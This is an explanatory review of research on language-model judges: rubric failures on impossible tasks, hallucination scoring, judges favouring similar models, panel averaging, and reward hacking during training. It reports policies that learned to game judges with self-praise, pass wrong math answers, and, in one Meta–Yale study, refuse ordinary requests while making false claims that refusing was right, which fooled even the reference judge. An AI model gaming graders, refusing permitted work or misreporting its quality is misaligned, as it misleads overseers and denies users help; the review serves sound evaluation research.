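A rubric can tell the judge to give credit for honest uncertainty, but developers increasingly have language models write the rubrics too. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what these rubrics reward when a question has no supported answer. Each of their 169 tasks pairs a few documents with a question that presses for a conclusion the documents can't support, for example because there is too little evidence or the sources contradict each other.

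One task asks for a single percentage, with no hedging, for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents mention no prevention trials and give no such probability. A Claude Sonnet model still wrote a rubric that awarded 20 of its 100 points for answering "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. An answer that asserted 0.0% scored 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents don't allow an estimate scored 36. The judge had followed the rubric, but the model that wrote it had mistaken missing evidence for evidence of no effect.

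To measure how often this happens, Qin and colleagues had eleven models write rubrics without telling them that the tasks were impossible. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score as highly as possible. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, used the rubric to score this answer and a prewritten honest one. Opus 5 then checked the designed answer against a list of what the documents do and don't support. The rubric failed if the designed answer made unsupported claims and still scored at least as high as the honest one.

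On 150 tasks, the failure rate ranged from 8% for rubrics written by Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 harder tasks, which the researchers chose because earlier rubrics had failed on them, it ranged from 36% to 98%. Most failures involved thin or conflicting evidence. In a breakdown for three Claude models, rubrics failed on 52% to 60% of the tasks with insufficient evidence but on none of those with a false premise.

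For comparison, the researchers wrote one generic rubric that asked for a decisive answer and penalized hedging. It failed on 64% of the hard tasks, and the rubrics from seven of the eleven models did at least as badly. Qin and colleagues suggest that detailed criteria can help an attacker by listing exactly which claims to make. Rubrics based on the list of supported claims never failed in 45 tasks. This suggests that Haiku could apply a good rubric, although the final check used the same list, so the result isn't independent confirmation.

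The measured failure rate depends heavily on which model does the final check. When the researchers kept 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only the checking model, the failure rate was 33% with Opus 5, 67% with a Gemini model and 76% with a GPT model. A benchmark author rated 40 answers without seeing Opus's verdicts and agreed with 38 of them. This is encouraging, but one rater and 40 answers are too few to establish which checker is right.

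With an extra instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence, the failure rate on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. The drops for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol could be due to chance, and many rubrics still failed with the instruction.

The rubrics did better when nobody was trying to exploit them. For 18 of the hard tasks, a Claude Sonnet model wrote five answers without seeing the rubric, and the judge picked the one with the highest score. The judge picked an honest answer in all 13 tasks that had one. The other 5 had none, so it chose a dishonest answer in 28% of tasks overall, compared with 44% for a random choice. A flawed rubric can still be useful for choosing among a few ordinary answers.

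### What happens when a benchmark penalizes errors?

AA-Omniscience, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, combines a language-model grader with a penalty for wrong answers. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 short questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt told models to answer only if they were confident. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each answer with a reference answer and assigned one of four grades. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an answer that admits uncertainty without giving a value counts as not attempted. The team chose this grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives.

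The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

so an error costs as much as a right answer earns, which puts the guessing threshold at 50%. Only three of the 36 models first tested scored above zero. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but it made so many errors that its index was about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had slightly lower accuracy, 36%, and the highest index, 4.8.

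The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate:

incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right. It is close to how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, but it leaves out lucky guesses. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

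More accurate models don't always guess less. Astra guessed this often despite having the second-highest accuracy on the benchmark, behind only Claude Fable 5.2. In the original test, Grok 4 and GPT-5 were equally accurate, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, but its hallucination rate was 26%. Comparing the 2025 and 2026 figures can't show whether models have improved, because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed questions that were public or too easy and added new ones.

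A low hallucination rate isn't enough to make a model useful, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. It would also have scored zero on the Omniscience Index, which would have placed it fourth in the original test. Artificial Analysis' overall ranking reduces this problem by counting accuracy and hallucination separately. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the overall score, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%.

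By our calculation, that weighting doesn't favor guessing. For a model with 40% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate, a guess raises the combined score only if it has more than about a 59% chance of being right. The hallucination rate divides errors by only the questions the model didn't get right, so each error counts for more than the 5% weight suggests. Another 10% of the overall score comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions. A language model grades those answers too, but only right answers count, so guessing can still raise the score and can't lower it.

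## Do judges favour models like themselves, and do panels help?

Language models now grade many answers written by themselves or by closely related models. Zheng and colleagues suspected in 2023 that GPT-4 favoured its own answers, but they had too little data to be sure. If judges do favour models like themselves, a developer can raise a model's score without improving its answers, either by choosing a related judge or by training the model to write like the judge.

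### Why a raw preference proves nothing

Suppose one model gets 80% of math questions right, another gets 60%, and their mistakes are independent. Exactly one of them is right on 44% of the questions (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), and on 73% of those it is the first model. A flawless judge would therefore pick the first model's answer on 73% of those questions. If the first model is the judge and picks its own answers at that rate, it looks like favoritism even though every verdict may be correct.

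A strong judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. The forum post *manipulating self preference in llms* treats a slight preference for better answers as tolerable and uses "disproportionate self-preference" only for a bias that leads the judge to accept weaker answers. The two are easier to separate in mathematics, where the correct answer determines which response is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead studies self-preference on open-ended tasks, which have no equally clear standard.

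A judge's preference for its own answers can still do harm even if it is justified on average. If the first model always picked its own answer, it would be right in 73% of those cases and wrong in the other 27%, which are the cases where a judge is supposed to catch its mistakes. To find the bias, researchers have to look at cases where the judge's own answer is worse or where the two answers are equally good.

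Much of the later work builds on Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), which defines self-preference as a judge scoring its own outputs above others that human annotators consider equally good. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person. It saw each pair in both orders and wasn't told who wrote which summary.

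Their method can reveal a bias without human labels. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average preference score of 0.7 against GPT-3.5's. If both models judged by the same standard, GPT-3.5 would give its own summaries 0.3, and the two scores would add up to 1. For every pair of models, the total exceeded 1, so when the judges disagreed, they leaned toward their own work. The total can't show which of the two is biased, or why. A model that prefers short summaries will write them and score them highly, whether or not it recognizes them as its own.

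Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own writing partly because they recognize it. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after training on 500 examples. The better a model was at recognizing its own summaries, the more it preferred them. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference when the researchers swapped the author labels, choosing whichever summary carried their own name. The other dataset showed no clear effect, and Llama 2 was a poor test because it reversed 89% of its preferences when the summaries changed places. The researchers say that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

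Another, simpler explanation doesn't require the judge to recognise its own output. A reader's comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* points out that a judge may work out its own answer to a question and compare it with the one it is grading. Two copies of the same model will tend to reach the same answer, right or wrong. If they always did, the judge would accept every mistake.

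### Comparing answers of equal quality

The largest of these comparisons, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 models. Each model answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points.

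Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models. The researchers counted a choice only if the model made it with the answers shown in both orders. As a baseline, they measured how often the same judge chose a given answer when other models had written both. Self-preference is the rate at which a judge chose its own answers minus this baseline. To check that each judge could tell good answers from bad, they also gave it 100 pairs whose scores were at least 2.5 points apart.

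| Judge | Correct on clear-cut pairs | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 87% | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 85% | 49.9% | 39.9% | +10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (0324) | 82% | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 83% | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

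Overall, eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. The judges in the table were about equally good at spotting the better answer in clear-cut pairs, but their self-preference ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. The quality of a model's own answers didn't predict its self-preference either. The paper's data support the claim that greater capability doesn't reduce the bias, but not the suggestion, made in places, that more capable models are more biased.

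A score near zero can reflect position bias rather than fairness. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.1, but its verdicts depended almost entirely on the order of the answers. It chose its own answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time, and it rarely chose other models' answers in both orders either.

The exact scores deserve some caution because the method doesn't fully hold quality fixed. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal, so two answers with the same score may not be equally good. If one comes from a stronger model, it is more likely to be the better answer, and a strong judge that picks it may be right. This can't explain the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose answers also scored well. That result could mean either that Claude is harsh on its own answers or that GPT-5 and Gemini overrate them. Three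 human experts agreed with the method on 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out either problem.

The baseline also fails to remove a judge's general taste in style, which the researchers say it does. Every pair of other models' answers enters the baseline twice, once with each answer as the target, so the baseline equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever style it likes. A judge that likes headings and also writes a lot of them would still get a positive score. This hardly matters for a leaderboard, because the judge's own model gains either way, but it matters for explaining the result. The judge may favour its own answers because it likes their style rather than because they are its own.

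Yang and colleagues reduced the bias somewhat by changing the prompt. They had the four most self-preferring judges pick a winner on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), then took the majority across the criteria. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. Most of the gain came from LongCat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%, while the average fall for the other three was less than a fifth. Asking judges to reason before the verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

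### Students, relatives and models with the same mistakes

A leaderboard can prevent a judge from favouring itself by leaving the judge's own answers out of the ranking, but the judge may still favour related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of judges that can handle images, looked at how judges built on Alibaba's Qwen models scored one another. Nine of the 12 scores favoured the related model. Chance alone would produce nine or more about 7% of the time if the scores were independent, so this is only weak evidence of a family bias.

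A judge can also be related to a model through training data. Developers often train small "student" models on text that a stronger model wrote, and *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour their own students. The bias was stronger for smaller students and on subjective questions. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), the judge and the model that wrote the data may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or they may belong to the same family. Outsiders can rarely check for any of these relationships because most developers don't disclose where their training data came from.

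Models with no known connection can also make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour models that share their mistakes. They gave 39 models the same 8,707 difficult questions in multiple-choice and free-text form. From the multiple-choice answers, they measured how accurate each model was and how closely its answers matched each judge's. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong, without reference answers.

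The similarity measure works like Cohen's kappa, but it defines chance agreement as the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. Two models therefore count as similar mainly when they give the same wrong answers, rather than when they are both right. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, at 51% to 41%. Accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, and that alone could have produced the pattern, so Goel and colleagues held accuracy constant. The correlation between similarity and score then ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges and was statistically significant for all nine. It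 was generally lower for the larger judges and lowest for Llama 3.3 70B.

This fits the explanation in the forum comment, since a judge will accept a model's errors if it would make the same ones. Giving the judge a reference answer should weaken the effect, but this experiment didn't test that. The result is only a correlation, because nobody has a way to make a model less similar to a judge without changing the model's abilities.

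Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models from a public leaderboard, grouped by accuracy, and found that models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Those models are now old, but if the trend has continued, a strong judge from another company is less independent of a developer's own model than the developer might expect.

In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, November 2026), models trained to have different characters scored the same stories. The judge's character changed its scores, but judges only slightly favored stories from their own character or model family. Judges from the author's model family were also no better at recognizing the author's character. Garg's results may be milder than Goel's partly because stories have no right answer, so the judges had less opportunity to share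 a factual mistake. Even without favoritism, a judge's character can distort a comparison between models graded by different judges.

### How much can a panel average out?

The obvious remedy is to combine the verdicts of several judges, known as a panel or jury. This dilutes any bias that only one member has. If one judge in three adds 3 points to its own model's answers and the other two are unbiased, their average score rises by only 1 point.

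Panels also reduce random error, but by how much depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose that n judges have errors with the same variance (a measure of spread), and that any two judges' errors have a correlation of r. Averaging their scores leaves this share of a single judge's error variance:

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent errors, r is 0 and the share is 1/n, so nine judges remove eight-ninths of the variance. With correlated errors, the share can never fall below r:

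| Correlation of errors | 3 judges | 9 judges | Limit with unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging nine judges reduces error about as much as averaging one and a half independent ones. The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, is only 20% lower than a single judge's. Going from three judges to nine triples the cost but reduces the error very little. Three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 would do better than any number of the original judges.

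The same thing happens with yes-or-no verdicts. If three judges each pass 20% of bad answers, a majority passes 10.4% when their errors are independent, but still 20% when they all pass the same bad answers. Asking one judge several times is usually the weakest kind of panel, and research has found that replacing one judge with another adds little when the errors are correlated.

The formula assumes judges of equal quality. If one judge has an error variance of 1 and two others each have a variance of 4, and their errors are independent, the average of the three has a variance of (1 + 4 + 4) / 9 = 1, the same as the first judge alone. Developers may therefore have to choose between a weaker judge whose mistakes differ from the other judges' and a stronger one that shares them. If every judge gives an extra half point for headings, the panel's average will include that half point however many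 judges it has.

Measuring r is also hard because it describes the judges' errors, not their scores. Two excellent judges will give similar scores because both are usually right, though their few errors may be unrelated, while two poor judges may do so because both favour confident prose. Telling these cases apart requires some independent knowledge of which scores are right.

### When judges agree for the wrong reasons

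*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) gives an example of the second kind. A model wrote an investment pitch for a Chinese startup offering for-profit tutoring to schoolchildren. Claude Opus 4.5 gave it 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9, praising its professional tone and clear structure. GPT-5.1 also scored it above 9. None of the three took into account that China had banned this kind of business in 2021. The judges came from three companies, about as varied a panel as most developers would assemble.

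In the full experiment, the same three judges scored 32 models' answers to 100 writing tasks at 11 temperature settings, for 105,600 evaluations in all. The judges ranked the models almost identically by average score, with a correlation of about 0.99. The ranking was not very difficult, because averaging over 100 tasks removes much of the noise and the models ranged from raw ones that could barely follow a request to some of the best open models of the time. On individual answers, the judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.72, so a panel can agree about a leaderboard and still disagree about which of two good answers deserves a reward.

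Agreement was also lower for better models. Song and colleagues argue that surface features are enough to identify bad writing but not to tell good answers apart. Another possible reason is that better models' answers vary less in quality, which tends to lower a correlation.

To test whether the judges were relying on surface features, the researchers had each judge write down what an expert would know about the task and which biases might affect its verdict, then write its own rubric and score the answer. Claude's score for the pitch fell to 6.5 and GPT's to 3.7, while Gemini still gave it 9.9. Across the tasks, correlations between judges fell by 34% for answers from DeepSeek-R1 and by 21% for answers from Qwen3-235B.

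Song and colleagues conclude that much of the original agreement was an illusion. The pitch supports this, but the overall drop in agreement is harder to interpret, because the judges were now using different rubrics as well as more knowledge. In another comparison, judges that wrote entirely separate rubrics had an average correlation of about 0.24. Giving them the same five headings, such as content and style, raised it to about 0.62, though each judge still wrote its own criteria. So different rubrics may account for much of the drop. Without human ratings, the experiment can't show which set of scores was more accurate.

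*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares judges with people on 2,430 pairs of answers about community health. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.445 between judges but 0.128 between judges and people. On a wider set of subjective ratings, judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, so human inconsistency is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The judges seem to have shared a standard that differed from people's. Adding more judges like these to a panel would bring its verdicts closer to that standard and leave them about as far from the human one.

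The study also shows how easily the choice of comparison can make a judge look better than it is. Comparing judges with the average of three human raters, instead of with one rater at a time, raised a correlation from 0.418 to 0.519. An average is less noisy than a single rating, so a judge compared with it can appear to agree with people better than people agree with one another.

Panels of models from different families can still help when their members notice different things. Once the judges had written down what they knew about the tutoring business, their median score for the pitch was 6.5, and one judge's 9.9 no longer decided the result. On a patent document that misused a concept from cryptography, Gemini gave 10, while Claude and GPT identified the error and gave 6.4 and 3.2. A developer using Gemini alone would have accepted both documents. The median was lower in both cases, and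 the wide spread of scores was a good reason to have a person review them.

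## What happens when models are trained or selected against a judge?

Most tests of judges use answers not tailored to the judge. Training repeatedly changes the model's answers in ways that raise the judge's score, so a weakness in the judge that affected only a few answers at first can end up affecting nearly all of them. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score goes up but the quality doesn't.

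### Why training finds a judge's biases

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias is the amount a judge consistently adds to an answer's score for features that don't make the answer better. On this definition, reward hacking occurs when the average bias rises during training while average true quality stays flat or falls.

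GRPO, the training method in most of the experiments below, compares several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but the judge gives one of them an extra half point because it ends with self-praise. That answer scores 0.44 points above the average and the other seven score 0.06 below it, so self-praise becomes a little more common. Noise in the scores also lifts some answers above the average, but it favors a different kind of answer each time, so its effects mostly cancel over thousands of groups. The bias favors the same kind every time, so training moves toward it. Real improvements also raise the score, but they get harder to find as training goes on, and on a hard question there may be none among the eight answers.

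True quality is hard to observe, so Wang and colleagues built judges with a known bias. One copy of the model Qwen3.5-27B graded each answer against a rubric. A second copy checked for one chosen feature, and the reward included a bonus of 0.5 whenever it found that feature. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians. In six of the eight combinations of dataset and feature, the small model learned to get the bonus. The reward kept rising while the score without the bonus fell or leveled off.

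Some biases took much longer to find than others. The odds ratio in this table compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers early in training. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in the successful ones.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | A set format | 0.86 | 301 |
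| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The policy found a bias sooner when the favored feature often appeared in good answers, presumably because training was already making such answers more common. Six runs with one small model are weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, a policy should quickly find a judge's bias toward headings, citations or extra detail, since good answers often have them.

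A policy can also miss a loophole. *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a 2026 paper on predicting reward hacking before training starts, describes a judge built to accept any answer without the usual box around the final result. One policy began exploiting this at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another policy, which the researchers hadn't primed, wrote only 5 of them in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw. Training can only reinforce what the policy tries, so a flawed judge may ruin some training runs without harming others.

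The damage may not show up on a leaderboard that uses an LLM judge. When Wang and colleagues trained their model with the self-praise bonus, its score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers, went from 10.3 to 10.5.

### A training score that rises while a reference score falls

The usual test for reward hacking is to score the same answers with a second, better grader that isn't used in training. The test goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied reward models, the learned scorers used in RLHF. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold standard. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimized policies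 against the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

This happened with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-n selection, in which the policy doesn't change at all and the reward model simply picks the highest-scoring of n answers. The gold score R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

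Here d measures how far the optimized answers have moved from the original model's, α sets the early gains, and β sets the later losses. By our calculation, best-of-n selection loses all its gains at twice the distance where they peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 2.7 times its own peak distance. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline was gentler. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers have since found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model.

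Noise alone wouldn't normally produce the fall. If a score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, higher-scoring answers are still better on average, though by less than their scores suggest. When quality and noise have equal variance, true quality rises half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

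Their policies weren't capable enough to actively manipulate the reward model, and they warned that the curves might break down for policies that were.

### Training on math without an answer key

In mathematics, researchers can compare a judge's score with the truth rather than with another model. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on school math problems. The only reward was a judge's opinion of whether the final answer was correct, and the judge saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer. The table shows results for a half-billion-parameter policy before and after 150 training steps, on problems it hadn't trained on.

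| Judge | Answers that were correct | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

Every judge accepted more answers after training, but none of the policies got better at math. The policy trained against the strongest judge at least did not get worse. A judge's size only roughly predicted its performance, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters performed very differently.

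As a control, Wang rewarded truly correct answers instead. This policy still didn't improve detectably, so its declines can be attributed to the judges but its failure to improve can't. A larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained about 5 percentage points with the true reward but didn't improve detectably with any judge.

The accepted mistakes were often ordinary. In one solution that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

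These models are tiny by current standards. With a more capable policy, training against a weaker judge can raise the policy's accuracy above the judge's own before reward hacking starts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition math, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. Flash Lite could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and climbed to 72.6%, compared with 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward. Its accuracy then fell while the scores the judge gave it kept rising.

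### Credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet

Developers increasingly use rubrics to train models on open-ended tasks, which have no answer key. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, distinguishes between two problems, that the judge may misapply the rubric and that the rubric may reward the wrong things.

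The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In one pair of runs, the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak. In another, it was gpt-oss-120b, a stronger open model from OpenAI. A panel of three reference judges from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results but was not used in training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% in both fields.

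Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and asked how many of them all three reference judges rejected. In symbols,

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three reject / weight of all new credits

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

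By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the policy's apparent improvement was not real, according to the panel. These figures are conservative in one way, because a credit counts as false only if every reference judge rejects it. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise.

The rate could also rise simply because the policy stops making real progress. Most of the remaining new credits would then be the judge's mistakes, even if the policy weren't causing more of them. Other evidence suggests that this doesn't fully explain the rise. The reward from GPT-4o-mini rose sharply while the panel's score flattened out. On HealthBench, which was not used in this training, the medical policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving on HealthBench until the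 end of training.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in all 53,447 false credits, and sorted the descriptions into three types (the examples here are invented):

- In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. The rubric asks for a drug's dose and its main side effect, and the answer gives only the dose.
- In 34.6%, the judge read something into the answer. The rubric asks for a warning against driving, and the judge infers one from a remark that the drug causes drowsiness.
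- In 29.4%, the judge matched the topic but not the claim. The rubric asks for a specific blood test, and the answer recommends "blood tests".

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A better judge therefore seems to make fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds. Splitting a two-part rubric criterion into two would remove some of the opportunities for these mistakes.

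### Rubrics that reward the wrong things

The second finding gives more reason to doubt that better judges will solve the problem. The researchers had the three reference judges compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge against the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't.

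The same judges made both comparisons, so the reversal comes from the rubric. On 7-point scales, the trained model's answers became more complete (by 1.07 points) but less factually correct (by 0.85), less relevant (by 1.10) and much less concise (by 2.91), and their overall quality fell by 1.02. Without a rubric, the trained model came closest to a draw in science with the stronger judge, where it won only 37.6% of the comparisons.

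Mahmoud and colleagues think the explanation lies in the rubrics' criteria. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2% of the rubric weight was for the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% was for the absence of errors or other faults. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what a good one should mention. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew longer and contained more false claims. Qin and colleagues' rubrics for impossible tasks had a similar fault, since they often gave credit for making a claim whether or not the evidence supported it.

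This explanation fits the data, but nobody has tested it by reweighting the rubrics and training again. The judges without a rubric might also be wrong, because they had to rate conciseness, which may have made them stricter about length than a patient would be. Still, judges more often err by favoring long and heavily formatted answers, and that bias can't explain why they preferred the shorter originals.

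The policy kept improving on HealthBench even though it lost to the original model when the judges had no rubric. HealthBench also uses rubrics, and 76% of their weight rewards answers for including something, so a rising HealthBench score may mostly mean that the answers mention more things.

### A policy that deceives the reference judge

All of this assumes that the reference judge is right when it disagrees with the training judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) reports a case in which the reference judge failed too.

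The researchers copied Gao and colleagues' design, with gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to predict its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, and had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. Each judge then supplied the reward for training three small chatbots.

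Training against judges that didn't reason led to ordinary reward hacking. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the training judge while their gold scores fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Giving a judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b didn't prevent it either, nor did a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the original model.

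With the reasoning judges, the gold score rose along with the training score, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, which on a graph looks like the first successful method. The researchers read 100 answers from one of these policies, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In every answer, it refused an ordinary request and surrounded the refusal with false claims that refusing was right.

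The trick also worked on a judge the policy had never encountered. Arena-Hard's creative-writing section uses GPT-4.1 to compare each model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The policy won 89.6% of these comparisons, ranking above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3, which won 92.4%. On Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, it won only 39.1%. A second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, used similar means to win 86.2% on the difficult prompts and 90.8% in creative writing. gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect the trick after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to warn about it.

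A developer who relied on the usual test would have passed this model. The training score and the reference score both rose, and the results on a public benchmark with a different judge, questions and format were consistent with them. Static agreement would not have revealed the problem either. One of the judges that led to ordinary hacking had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.88 with the gold standard, slightly higher than the 0.86 of the reasoning judge that led to the deception.

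How far this undermines the use of stronger judges as ground truth depends on why the trick also worked on judges the policy wasn't trained against. The training judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without it, ordinary reward hacking returned and the gold score fell. A plausible explanation is that the training judges had also picked up gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses, so the policy could learn to exploit them during training. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so the study doesn't show whether the trick would work on judges from other companies. The two other chatbots didn't do as well on Arena-Hard, which suggests that a policy won't always find such a trick.

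Mahmoud and colleagues' panel is a better reference in these respects. Its members come from three companies, none of them was used to create the training judges, and they detected when the trained model got worse. The panel also agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as experts agree with one another, though it could still share some weaknesses with the training judges. A strong reference judge is good at catching mistakes that only a weaker judge would make, but it offers much less protection when the policy has found something that fools both.

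### Selecting against a judge without training

A model's answers can exploit a judge even if the developer never trains the model against it. Gao and colleagues' gold score also fell when they only picked the best of many answers. Something similar can happen when people use a judge to choose between prompts, settings or designs.

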